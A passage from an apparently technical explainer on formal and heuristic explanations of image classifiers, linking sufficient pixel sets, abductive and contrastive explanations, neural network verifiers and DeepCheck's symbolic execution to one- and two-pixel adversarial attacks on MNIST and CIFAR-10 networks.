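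The repeats matter because one split can be uninformative. If the decisive object is in the middle of the picture, all four rectangles may seem equally important. In one example, a person stands in front of a bus. The map of responsibility was crude after one round. Further rounds produced a peak on each side of the person, and after 100 rounds the stronger peak was around the rear tyre. Pixels around that tyre were enough for the label "bus". Pixels around the front tyre were enough only when combined with a small piece of the rear one.

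The number of network runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels. In tests by Chockler and colleagues, the sets averaged 3% to 5% of the image. The last step doesn't remove pixels that later additions have made redundant, so some sets are larger than necessary.

ReX also assumes that the most important pixels lie in the most important rectangles. That assumption would fail for a decisive pixel surrounded by unimportant ones. Chockler and colleagues say they do not encounter such cases in practice, but accept that they are possible, especially in adversarial images. ReX may therefore be poor at finding the pixels that a few-pixel attack has changed.

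### Fifteen networks compared

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* used ReX to compare 15 ImageNet networks on 1,000 images. The networks came from three convolutional families (Inception, ResNet and the newer ConvNeXt) and two transformer families (ViT and EVA). The table shows one network from each family, on the 500 images with known labels.

| Network | Average set, % of image | When correct | When wrong | Accuracy |
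|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge (v1) | 5.0 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 89.0% |
| EVA Giant | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 89.4% |
| ViT Large | 9.9 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 90.0% |
| ResNet152-D | 13.4 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 82.8% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 25.0 | 24.6 | 26.5 | 81.4% |

The table includes the smallest and largest averages among all 15 networks. Accuracy alone does not explain the differences, since ViT Large is the most accurate network but needs about twice as many pixels as EVA Giant.

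The sets were larger when the network was wrong, by 2.6 percentage points on average after allowing for differences between networks. But on CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues had found smaller sets for misclassified images at every confidence threshold. Their search had to reach a fixed confidence, while ReX stops as soon as the right label ranks first. The networks and images also differed. Both results can be true, but together they make set size an unreliable sign that the network is wrong.

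The search method also has a large effect on the sizes. Inception v3 needed 23.9% of the image to keep the label with ReX, but only 9.1% to keep it with at least 90% confidence with the gradient-based search. Part of the gap arises because the gradient-based search covered only images that the network had classified with at least 90% confidence. Even so, some of ReX's sets are probably far from the smallest possible.

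Different networks also relied on different parts of the image. The Dice coefficient measures how much two sets of pixels overlap. It is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Among the best network of each family, on images they all classified correctly, the average ranged from 0.14 between EVA Giant and Inception V4 to 0.30 between ConvNeXt and ViT Large. Pixels that are enough for one network may not be enough for another, even one of the same design. Carter and colleagues found that one ResNet18 reached 94.8% accuracy using 5% of the pixels, while a second ResNet18, trained separately on the same data, reached 25.8% on those same pixels.

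### Sets that are also necessary

A set of pixels can be sufficient for a label without being necessary, because the rest of the image may contain enough evidence to keep the label when the set is masked. Kelly and Chockler therefore define a complete explanation as a set of pixels that preserves the label when only those pixels are kept and changes it when only those pixels are masked. No smaller set within it may do both.

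Their algorithm goes down ReX's pixel ranking, adding each pixel to a blank copy of the image and masking it in a full copy. It stops when the first copy has the original label and the second has lost it. The user can also require the first copy to reach a chosen share of the original confidence. In the ladybug photograph, masking the complete explanation changes the label to "leaf beetle". In a photograph of a colobus monkey, it changes the label to "guenon", another monkey, which suggests that the classifier used the masked pixels to separate two similar classes rather than to identify a monkey.

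Across three networks and three datasets, sufficient sets averaged 2,173 pixels, or about 4% of the image. Sets that also matched the original confidence averaged about 53%. With the ranking from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on masked copies of the image, the averages were about 14% and 54%. The choice of ranking therefore affected the size of the sufficient sets much more than the number of pixels needed to match the confidence. A small sufficient set can account for the label while leaving out most of the pixels that determine the network's confidence.

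*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses these sets to audit medical classifiers. Suppose a network labels a brain scan "no tumour". The method finds the most similar scan that the network labels "tumour" and takes the pixel values from that scan's explanation. It then moves the values in a small patch of the first scan towards these, step by step, until the label changes. If this fails, it tries a larger patch.

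Using values from complete explanations, the method changed the label of 85% of 560 brain scans within a tight limit on visible difference. It changed the label of 67% of 277 photographs of skin lesions within a looser limit. Methods that use a second network to generate the new image succeeded more often on the skin photographs when large changes were allowed, but they altered much more of the picture. Kelly and colleagues are looking for what the classifier labels as disease, so the patch does not have to look like a real tumour. They did not test patches filled with unrelated values, so it is hard to tell how much the explanation's values contribute beyond the patch's position and size.

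### Matching the network's internal activity

In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) look for pixels that preserve the network's activations, the outputs of its internal units, as well as its label. For each image, they train a small second network to draw a mask. The training objective favours masks that keep the label, the class probabilities and the activations in several layers close to those for the full image. It penalises masks that are large, scattered or partly transparent. A further term favours masks that preserve the label when the hidden area is filled with random noise.

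On MNIST, the masks kept 1% to 2% of the pixels, or about 8 to 16 of the 784, while preserving the label and the confidence. In an ImageNet photograph of an Entlebucher, a breed of dog, about 5% of the pixels were enough, and the confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. The mask for another dog included its leash, which suggests that the network had learned to associate leashes with that class.

The size of a mask depends partly on how heavily the researchers choose to penalize its area. Without that penalty, the mask spreads to cover the whole object, and Suhail and colleagues set the penalties separately for each of their ImageNet comparisons. They do not report how closely the final activations matched those for the full image, so their results show that the network can predict the same label from very few pixels, but not that it processes those pixels as it did the full image.

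### Did the network use these pixels?

Even if a network can classify an image from a few pixels, it did not necessarily use those pixels to classify the full image. One set of pixels from the ladybug photograph was enough for the label "eft", yet the network did not call the full photograph an eft. A sufficient set shows what the network does with a different image, in which everything that might count against the label is blank.

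Carter and colleagues defend the inference by pointing out that their sets contain only unaltered pixels, so the patterns are in the original images. But the arrangement of those pixels on a blank background is new. Their method searches the 2^1,024 possible masks for a CIFAR-10 image to find one that keeps the output high, much as an attacker searches for effective changes.

Masking the set in the full image tests more directly whether the network needed those pixels. If the label changes, the network did need them, at least with that baseline. If the label stays the same, the network may still have used them, because the remaining pixels can be enough to produce the label, as with the two redundant white pixels that occlusion misses.

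Many images have several sufficient sets with no pixels in common, so no single set can be the whole reason for the label. One response is to report them all. Masking every set that backward selection returns is guaranteed to take the confidence below the threshold, so the evidence for the decision must lie somewhere in those sets. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, look for as many sets as they can, building them from image segments instead of single pixels. They then translate the segments into named parts, such as a bird's head and wing, to see which combinations recur across a class. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* uses only the highest-ranked set and does not claim that it is the only relevant information.

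Another difficulty is that, with 1,000 classes, a label can come first with a very small probability. Kelly and Chockler show a washbasin that a network classified correctly with a confidence of 0.6 from the full photograph but only 0.04 from the sufficient set. A threshold can exclude such cases, and Rathore and Tadepalli require 90% of the original score. But if the original score was low, a masked image can reach 90% of it while another class comes first. Requiring both the label and the confidence, as Kelly and Chockler do, is therefore safer.

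The three CIFAR-10 networks were on average 1 to 4 percentage points more confident on the selected 5% of pixels than on the full images. The search had removed pixels that counted against the label, and those pixels had contributed to the networks' output on the full images. High confidence on a subset is therefore not enough to show that the subset explains the original prediction.

The objection that masked images are unlike the training data applies here too. EXP-CAM fills the hidden area with noise to check that the label doesn't depend on one particular background. But noise is also unfamiliar to the network, and this tests only a sample of backgrounds, whereas an abductive explanation must hold for all of them. Another approach is to train the network on images with missing pixels. Carter and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with a random 20% of the pixels set to zero,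 and these networks needed larger sufficient sets than ordinary ones. Carter and colleagues suggest that the missing pixels disrupted the spurious patterns. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, by contrast, suggests that a network with small sets copes well with masked images. If that were the whole explanation, training with missing pixels should have made the sets smaller.

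## How are guaranteed explanations related to few-pixel attacks?

Checking that a set of pixels keeps the label on a black background tests only one change to the rest of the image. An abductive explanation must keep the label under every possible change, including those an attacker would choose. Abductive explanations are closely tied to attacks because a complete list of them determines all the minimal ways to flip the label, and vice versa.

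### Exact definitions

Let x be an image with label y, let S be a set of its pixels, and let z be any image of the same size. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions, which amount to the following.

S guarantees the label: for every z, if z_i = x_i for all i in S, then label(z) = y

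S can flip the label: for some z, z_i = x_i for all i outside S, and label(z) ≠ y

An abductive explanation is a set of pixels whose values guarantee the label, and a contrastive explanation is a set of pixels that can be changed to flip it. Neither contains a smaller set that does the same.

The first condition is very demanding because it must hold for every z. Fixing 20 pixels of a 784-pixel greyscale digit leaves 256^764 possible images, almost all of them noise, and the classifier must give every one of them the same label.

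Suppose an attacker flips the label of an image x by recolouring one pixel p. The altered image z agrees with x everywhere except at p, so {p} can flip the label. Its only smaller subset is the empty set, which changes nothing. Any successful one-pixel attack therefore gives a contrastive explanation of size one, {p}, and p is a critical pixel.

Larger attacks may change more pixels than they need to. A successful attack may change five pixels, for example, when the contrastive explanation contains only two of them. Conversely, *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that a contrastive explanation of k pixels always yields an attack that changes k pixels. The size of the smallest contrastive explanation is therefore the minimum number of pixels that an attack on that image must change to succeed.

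### The duality and its proof

Ignatiev, Narodytska, Marques-Silva and a colleague proved in 2020 that abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes each abductive explanation as a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set shares at least one pixel with every set in a collection, and it is minimal if dropping any of its pixels would make it miss one of those sets. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces the idea to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faults in systems.

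The proof takes four steps.

1. A set that guarantees the label shares a pixel with every set that can flip it. If the two had no pixel in common, an attacker could flip the label without touching the first set, and the guarantee would be false.
2. A set S that hits every contrastive explanation guarantees the label. If it didn't, some image would agree with x on S and have a different label. The pixels where that image differs from x can flip the label, and they all lie outside S. Among them is a contrastive explanation, which S would miss.
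3. The sets that guarantee the label are therefore exactly the sets that hit every contrastive explanation. The minimal ones must also be the same, and these are the abductive explanations.
4. For the reverse, take a set T that hits every abductive explanation. If T could not flip the label, the pixels outside T would guarantee it, and they would contain an abductive explanation that T misses. So T can flip the label. By step 1, every set that can flip the label hits every abductive explanation, so the minimal sets match here too.

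The argument holds for any classifier. It implies that every critical pixel p belongs to every abductive explanation, because a set can hit {p} only by containing p. If an image has 30 critical pixels, each of its abductive explanations therefore contains at least 30 pixels.

The duality also shows which pixels an attacker can ignore. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) notes that a pixel is in some abductive explanation exactly when it is in some contrastive one. If a pixel is in neither kind, any attack that changes it can leave it unchanged and still work, though the other pixels may need different colours. If an image has two abductive explanations with no pixel in common, it has no critical pixel, since a critical pixel would have to be in both. Similarly, k + 1 abductive explanations that don't overlap rule out every k-pixel attack.

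### The three-pixel example again

The classifier from the first section computes s = 2a − 3b + 0.5c − 0.1 and returns label A when s is positive. For the image (1, 0, 1), the contrastive explanations are {b} and {a, c}. A set that hits both must contain b and at least one of a and c, so the duality gives {a, b} and {b, c} as the abductive explanations, which a direct check confirms.

| Pixels kept at their original values | Lowest s over all values of the others | Is label A guaranteed? |
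|---|---|---|
| a | −1.1 | no |
| b | −0.1 | no |
| c | −2.6 | no |
| a, b | 1.9 | yes |
| a, c | −0.6 | no |
| b, c | 0.4 | yes |

With a black baseline, the minimal sufficient sets were {a} and {c}. Neither guarantees the label, because changing b can still flip it. The two sets have no pixel in common, yet the image has a critical pixel. ReX and backward selection can find several separate sufficient sets with a baseline, but finding them is therefore no evidence that an image is safe from one-pixel attacks.

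Kelly and Chockler define an intermediate kind of explanation, a set of pixels that keeps the label under each of a chosen collection of maskings instead of only one. A larger collection gives stronger assurance but not a guarantee.

### Computing an explanation with a verifier

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network and a range of allowed values for each pixel. It tries either to prove that every image within those ranges gets the same label or to find a counterexample. Many verifiers first compute upper and lower limits on the logits over the whole range. If these limits are too loose to decide, the verifier picks a ReLU unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's output is zero and one where it is positive. The number of cases can double with each split, so the run time can grow exponentially, and in practice verifiers have a time limit.

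Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, use a verifier to build an explanation as follows.

1. Rank the pixels and fix them all at their original values.
2. Free the next pixel in the ranking, together with those already freed, and run the verifier.
3. If the verifier proves that the label cannot change, leave the pixel free. Otherwise, fix it for good.
4. Continue until every pixel has had its turn. The fixed pixels are the explanation.

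One pass over the pixels is enough to find a minimal set, provided the verifier always reaches an answer. Freeing more pixels only adds to the images that the guarantee must cover, so a pixel that was unsafe to free earlier remains unsafe. Sets found with a baseline lack this property, which is why a few extra pixels could turn a "ladybug" into an "eft". Kelly and Chockler argue that abductive explanations are unsuitable for image classifiers because computing them efficiently requires a classifier that is linear or monotonic. VeriX requires neither property, although its run time supports their point about efficiency.

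In the three-pixel image, suppose we try to free the pixels in the order a, b, c. Freeing a is safe, since s stays at 0.4 or above. Freeing b as well is not safe, so b stays fixed. Freeing c along with a can lower s to −0.1, so c also stays fixed, and the resulting explanation is {b, c}. The counterexample for c also changes a, so c belongs to this explanation without being critical. The order c, b, a gives {a, b} instead.

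The order in which pixels are checked also affects the size of the set. VeriX starts with the pixels whose deletion or inversion changes the network's confidence least. On MNIST, this gave minimal sets of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for the minimal sets found using random orders.

Finding the smallest set is a harder problem, and *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, uses hitting sets to solve it. The algorithm keeps a list of sets that the explanation must hit, computes the smallest set that hits them all, and checks whether it guarantees the label. If it doesn't, the counterexample is a successful attack, and the pixels it changes form another set for the list. In the three-pixel image, the list might start with {b}. Fixing b alone fails because changing a and c can change the label, so {a, c} joins the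 list. The next candidate, such as {a, b}, hits both sets and succeeds. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that this method is often faster than searching for the smallest explanation directly, even though computing a smallest hitting set is NP-hard. Wu and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for images and settle for a minimal set.

### Faster methods

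VeriX's run time rises steeply with image size because it runs its verifier once per pixel, according to *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025). *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which tries to free half of the pixels at once and divides the group further only if that fails. VeriX+ also ranks the pixels better, using bounds on how far the predicted class's logit could fall when each pixel changes. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) presents a method that works on a simplified version of the network and refines it where necessary, which cut computation time by 41% on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10.

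Pixels that are each safe to free alone may not be safe to free together, as with a and c in the three-pixel image. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by calculating, for each rival class, the most that each pixel could add to that class's score relative to the predicted one. It frees a group of pixels only if these limits add up to less than the margin for every rival class. In the example, the limits are 2 for a, 3 for b and 0.5 for c, and the margin is 2.4. Either a or c fits within the margin, but their total of 2.5 exceeds it. In a deep network these limits are overestimates, so FAME may keep pixels fixed that were safe to free.

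FAME also uses attacks to save time. If an attack flips the label by changing one more pixel along with those already freed, that pixel must stay fixed, and the program can fix any number of such pixels at once. On a small convolutional MNIST network, adding FAME to VeriX+ reduced the average set from 160 pixels to 114 and the time from 57 seconds to 34. But on a fully connected network for traffic signs, the sets grew from 313 pixels to 333, although the time fell from 56 seconds to 9. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

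### Letting the free pixels move only a little

In all of these results for VeriX and its successors, the free pixels can only take values within a distance ε of the original. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves that the duality still holds under this restriction, as long as both kinds of explanation use the same limit.

The explanation can depend on the choice of ε. For one MNIST image of a zero, Wu and colleagues found that no pixel needed to be fixed when each could change by up to 1% of the brightness range, so the explanation was empty. The set of fixed pixels grew as they raised ε to 5%, 10% and eventually 100%.

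The table shows average results under such limits. The VeriX and VeriX+ figures come from the 2024 comparison. FaVeX is a newer program, described in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025).

| Program | Dataset | Network | ε, % of range | Fixed pixels | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | MNIST | small convolutional | 5 | 106 (13%) | 439 |
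| VeriX+ | MNIST | small convolutional | 5 | 101 (13%) | 42 |
| VeriX | CIFAR-10 | small convolutional | 1 | 665 (65%) | 1,617 |
| VeriX+ | CIFAR-10 | small convolutional | 1 | 554 (54%) | 371 |
| FaVeX | MNIST | 20 ReLU units | 10 | 71 (9%) | 21 |
| FaVeX | MNIST | 230,000 ReLU units | 25 | 457 (58%) | 4,447 |
| FaVeX | CIFAR-10 | 230,000 ReLU units | 6 | 733 (72%) | 6,533 |

The rows for the largest network are averages over only three images, and sizes can't be compared across most rows because the limits differ. But run time clearly grows, from seconds to more than an hour per image.

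On the largest network, the verifier often ran out of time, and the usual procedure fixes a pixel whenever this happens. This way, an explanation took about 4 hours on MNIST and 7 hours on CIFAR-10, and the verifier found no counterexamples, so nobody could tell which of the fixed pixels were needed. De Palma and colleagues instead put such pixels in a separate "unknown" group and let their values vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. Of the 457 pixels in the MNIST row, 207 had a counterexample and 249 were unknown, and the guarantee requires fixing both groups.

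ReX and backward selection gave conflicting results on whether wrong predictions depend on more pixels than correct ones. In VeriX+, the sets for a small MNIST network averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones, which agrees with ReX. However, wrong predictions often have small margins, which leave less room to free pixels. Training the network on attacked images reduced the average for correct predictions to 128.

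A distance limit weakens the connection with few-pixel attacks. If each pixel in the three-pixel image can change by at most 0.5, no single pixel can flip the label, and {a, b} is the only pair that can, taking s to −0.1. By the duality, the abductive explanations are then {a} and {b}. The explanation {a} leaves out b, even though turning b fully white would flip the label by itself. A few-pixel attacker can use any colour, so the sets in the table need not contain the image's critical pixels.

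### When the sets are too large to read

Without a distance limit, most of the images that the guarantee must cover are noise. Wu and colleagues say that covering them is neither necessary nor realistic, and can make explanations too coarse to be useful. A limit doesn't always solve the problem. De Palma and colleagues show a digit whose ordinary explanation covers so much of the image that they don't consider it meaningful.

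However, some of the extra pixels are informative. For a handwritten 2, VeriX fixed parts of the white stroke and black pixels on the left and in the middle. If those black pixels turned white, the digit might become a 0 or a 3. Attribution with a black baseline misses such pixels, as it missed b.

A set of pixels without a guarantee can also fail on familiar backgrounds. Wu and colleagues tested Anchors, a method that selects segments of an image and checks them on samples. They kept the selected segments and filled in the rest from other images in the same dataset, 1,000 times per image. The classifier kept the same label every time for only 37 of 100 MNIST explanations.

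For few-pixel attacks, it would be more suitable to limit how many free pixels can change, but not their colours. Nearly all of the image would then stay the same, so the guarantee would not have to cover pure noise. If only one free pixel could change at a time, the abductive explanation would be the set of all critical pixels. FAME limits the number of changing pixels, but only as a step towards tighter bounds, and together with a small ε.

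Another response is to stop explaining in pixels. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) argue that pixels are the wrong level for human readers. They work with networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples, called prototypes. In their illustration, a network labels a bird "royal penguin", and the explanation is its royal beak, with a similarity score of 8. A second bird has the same beak score but scores higher on the prototypes for an emperor penguin, and the network labels it "emperor penguin", so the beak score alone does not guarantee the label. Their method adds conditions on the internal features until the label must follow. It uses the geometry of distances between features and prototypes and needs no verifier.

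Canizales and colleagues locate named concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest", as directions in the network's internal representation. They then look for minimal sets of concepts that keep the label when all the others are erased. A "ship" label, for instance, may need only "harbour". They use the duality to list the abductive and contrastive sets together. Checking every combination of erased concepts would take exponential time, so they assume that restoring a concept never loses the original label. Each check then takes only one run of the network. They present evidence for this assumption but do not prove it for every network, and it resembles the assumption about pixels that failed for the ladybug.

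Both methods make explanations easier to read, but their guarantees apply to internal features or erased concepts. Recolouring one pixel can change many internal features, so an explanation based on those features cannot show which pixels are critical.

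## How does symbolic execution find important pixels and one- and two-pixel attacks?

Symbolic execution is a technique for testing computer programs. It treats part of a program's input as an unknown, X, and works out what the program would compute for any value of X. In 2018, Gopinath and colleagues applied it to image classifiers with a program called DeepCheck, which uses the same calculation to rank an image's pixels by importance and to search for one- and two-pixel attacks. This allowed an early comparison between the pixels that attribution identifies as important and the pixels that can change the label.

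### A network as a program with branches

When a program reaches an instruction such as "if X > 0, do this, otherwise do that", it can take either of two branches. Symbolic execution records the condition for each branch. The conditions along one route through the program form that route's path condition. A solver searches for values that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. Given a path condition, it either finds an input that makes the program follow that route or shows that none exists.

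Neural networks usually contain no "if" instructions, so DeepCheck rewrites every ReLU as one: if x > 0, return x, otherwise return 0. When the network runs on an image, each unit takes one of these two branches. The activation pattern is the list of which units were positive and which were zero, and each pattern corresponds to one path through the program.

Even 30 units have about a billion conceivable patterns, although many can't occur. DeepCheck avoids this problem by analysing only the path that a given image takes. Programmers call this "concolic" execution, from "concrete" and "symbolic", because it runs a program on real values while tracking unknowns.

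### Adding up the coefficients

On a fixed path, each logit is a linear formula in the pixel values, because a positive unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged and a zero unit passes on nothing. For class j,

f_j(x) = C_j,1 x₁ + C_j,2 x₂ + … + C_j,n x_n + B_j

where C_j,i is the coefficient of pixel i and B_j is a constant. DeepCheck works out the coefficients while it runs the network, by keeping a list of n numbers for every unit.

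1. The list for pixel i starts with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.
2. At each unit, DeepCheck multiplies the lists from the previous layer by the connecting weights and adds them together.
3. If the unit's value is positive, it keeps the new list. Otherwise it replaces the list with zeros.
4. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the logits.

These coefficients equal the gradient of the logit. Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues say in their 2019 paper on DeepCheck, *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, that any gradient method could have supplied them. DeepCheck uses its own method because it needs similar formulas for the attack.

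A small network shows the procedure. Take the same white, black, white image as before, (a, b, c) = (1, 0, 1), and a network with three ReLU units and two classes:

h₁ = max(0, 3a − b + 2c)

h₂ = max(0, 3a + b)

h₃ = max(0, 3b − 1)

logit A = h₁

logit B = h₂ + 2h₃ − 0.2

| | Coefficient of a | Coefficient of b | Coefficient of c | Constant | Value for this image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
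| h₂ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| h₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit A | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Logit B | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 2.8 |

The label is A, with a margin of 2.2. The third unit's sum is −1, so its list is all zeros and it adds nothing to the formula for logit B.

### Three importance scores

DeepCheck offers three scores, all based on the coefficients of the predicted class l.

co_i = C_l,i

abs_i = |C_l,i|

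coi_i = C_l,i × x_i

The score abs is the saliency map applied to one logit, and coi is gradient times input. In the small network, all three scores rank a first, c second and b last.

### Constraints for an attack

To look for an attack on one or two pixels, DeepCheck treats the values of those pixels as unknowns and keeps the rest of the image fixed. It then asks Z3, an off-the-shelf solver, for values that meet three requirements:

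- Every ReLU unit takes the same branch as it did for the original image.
- Some class r other than l has the highest logit.
- The new pixel values are within the allowed range.

The coefficients keep the constraints short because DeepCheck can use them to write each unit's sum as a formula in one or two unknowns, with the contributions of all the fixed pixels combined into a constant. According to Gopinath and colleagues, a path condition built in the straightforward way can be hard for a modern solver to handle even with a single unknown.

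If Z3 finds a solution, the attack works by construction. However, the solution is a real number, and storing it in an image would require rounding it to one of 256 grey levels.

### The exact condition for a flip

Suppose we change pixel i by an amount d and no unit switches. The logit of the current label l changes by C_l,i × d, and the logit of a rival r changes by C_r,i × d. The rival overtakes when

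f_r(x) + C_r,i d > f_l(x) + C_l,i d

which rearranges to

(C_r,i − C_l,i) × d > f_l(x) − f_r(x).

If r is the runner-up, the right-hand side is the margin. The pixel's range limits d, and so does the requirement that no unit switches. Each of these restrictions is an upper or lower limit on d, so for a single pixel, a few divisions and comparisons would be enough to determine whether a suitable d exists, without a solver.

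None of DeepCheck's three scores measures the left-hand side of this condition. All three ignore the rival's coefficient, and co and abs also ignore how far the pixel can move. The third score, coi, partly accounts for that distance, because with the pattern fixed it equals the fall in the label's logit when the pixel turns black. It does not measure the effect of making the pixel brighter. In the small network, pixel a has the top score on all three measures, but its coefficient is 3 in both logits, so changing it moves both by the same amount and the margin stays at 2.2.

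With two pixels the effects add up:

(C_r,i − C_l,i) d_i + (C_r,j − C_l,j) d_j > f_l(x) − f_r(x)

Changing two pixels can flip the label when changing either one alone can't, because their effects on the margin add up. In the small network, blacking out c alone lowers the margin from 2.2 to 0.2, and raising b to 0.3 alone lowers it only to 1.6. Doing both lowers it to −0.4, which changes the label to B. A second pixel can also help indirectly, by keeping a unit from switching so that the first pixel can change further.

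However, b alone can flip the label once it is brighter than 0.525. At 0.6, the third unit is positive, and logit B (5.0) exceeds logit A (4.4). DeepCheck would miss this attack because the third unit was zero in the original image. It would report that the image has no critical pixel and that b and c work only as a pair, even though {b} is a contrastive explanation by itself.

### An experiment on ten digits

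Gopinath and colleagues tested DeepCheck on one fully connected MNIST network with three hidden layers of ten units each and ten outputs. The network was trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images and was 92% accurate. They took ten of these images, one for each digit, and tried all 784 pixels in each image separately. The 306,936 possible pairs of pixels were too many to try, so they tested only the 741 pairs formed from the 39 pixels with the highest coi scores, the top 5%.

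In the image of a 3, for example, the pixel with the largest coefficient, 1.137, is in the second-lowest row, far from where the middle of a digit would be. Multiplying the coefficients by the pixel values ranks a pixel near the centre first instead. Only one pixel was critical, and turning it black changed the label to 8. It ranked 21st by coi, 169th by co and 254th by abs. Trying pixels row by row from the top left would have taken 346 attempts to reach it.

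DeepCheck found that 93 of the 741 pixel pairs for the same image changed the label, again always to 8. Thirty-eight of these pairs included the critical pixel and 55 did not. A search through the coi ranking would have found a pair that changed the label among the top three pixels, long before it reached the critical pixel.

The table gives the results for all ten images. "Critical" here means able to flip the label alone without changing the activation pattern.

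| Digit | Critical pixels | First found, scan order | First found, abs | First found, co | First found, coi | Two-pixel attacks | Attacks with no critical pixel | Top coi pixels needed for a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 244 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 548 | 60 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 489 | 60 | 23 | 6 | 198 | 87 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 516 | 119 | 66 | 19 | 48 | 10 | 19 |
| 3 | 1 | 346 | 254 | 169 | 21 | 93 | 55 | 3 |
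| 4 | 6 | 71 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 260 | 114 | 2 |
| 5 | 36 | 103 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 463 | 100 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 486 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 287 | 186 | 2 |
| 7 | 47 | 156 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 651 | 75 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 211 | 142 | 86 | 19 | 111 | 36 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 240 | 169 | 98 | 13 | 171 | 96 | 2 |

### How well the rankings find critical pixels

Every image had at least one critical pixel, and there were 126 critical pixels in all. In every image, at least one of the 21 pixels ranked highest by coi was critical, and in four images the top-ranked pixel was critical.

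Scan order is a weak baseline because it starts in the blank margin above the digit. Trying pixels in random order should reach the first of k critical pixels after about 785/(k + 1) attempts on average. For the 7, which has 47 critical pixels, that is about 16 attempts, compared with 156 in scan order. But coi also beats random order on every image, usually by a lot. For the 3, random order would take about 393 attempts on average.

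A ranking can lead quickly to one critical pixel and still miss most of the others. The top 39 pixels by coi contained 60 of the 126 critical pixels, compared with 22 for co and 18 for abs. A random choice of 39 pixels would contain about six. The top 235 pixels, or 30% of the image, contained only 74 critical pixels by coi and 72 by abs, so each ranking still missed more than 50.

The likely reason is the black background. Every black pixel has a coi score of zero, so the ranking begins with the white stroke's pixels, and most of the critical pixels are on or near the stroke. This helps at the start of the ranking, but coi doesn't distinguish black pixels that would flip the label when brightened from those that would have no effect. The 2019 paper by Gopinath and colleagues acknowledges that coi's advantage on MNIST is a little obvious because the background is zero.

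That paper also tests DeepCheck on a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative, whose inputs have no black background. For 11 reviews, it compares changing the most important words with changing randomly chosen words. Choosing words by importance took fewer changes in seven reviews and more in four. In one review it took 3 changes instead of 14, and in another 17 instead of 9. This is some evidence that the ranking helps outside MNIST, though the sample is very small.

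### Pairs in which neither pixel is critical

The total of 2,830 two-pixel attacks is inflated by pairs that include a critical pixel. Such a pair always works, because the other pixel can keep its original value. A single critical pixel among the 39 therefore produces 38 successful pairs, which is exactly the number found for the image of a 3. In eight of the ten images, the same calculation gives the reported number of attacks that include a critical pixel. For the 6 and the 7, the reported attacks outnumber the possible pairs, apparently because a pair counts once for each wrong label it can produce.

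The other 819 attacks, between 10 and 186 per image, are more informative. In the eight images where the counts match, 4,594 of the tested pairs contained no critical pixel, and at most 558 (12%) of these flipped the label. All 4,594 pairs came from the top of the coi ranking, so the share among arbitrary pairs is probably lower.

Nine of the ten images had a working pair among their top four pixels, which form only six pairs, and in seven images the top two were enough. In five of those seven, though, one of the two pixels was already critical. The images of 1, 3, 8 and 9 are better evidence because each had a working pair of highly ranked pixels that both ranked above any critical pixel. For the 2, DeepCheck needed the top 19 pixels to find a pair, and the 19th was the critical pixel.

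So pixels that cannot flip the label alone may do so together, and a list of critical pixels can seriously understate what an attacker who can change two pixels can do. It is less certain how many of the 819 attacks need both pixels. One of the two might have been enough if DeepCheck had let a unit switch, as with b in the small network.

### The cost of keeping one activation pattern

If no solution exists, the network is proved robust only to changes in the chosen pixels that keep the original activation pattern. This would not rule out the attack on b in the small network. The 2019 paper by Gopinath and colleagues describes the result more broadly, as a proof that the network is robust to changes in those pixels.

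For single pixels in MNIST, trial and error is more complete than symbolic execution. Trying the other 255 grey levels at each of 784 pixels finds every one-pixel attack, regardless of which units activate, and takes 199,920 runs, which is easy for a network this small. Trying every pair of pixels with every combination of grey levels would take about 20 billion runs, so a solver that handles all the values of two pixels at once has an advantage for pairs.

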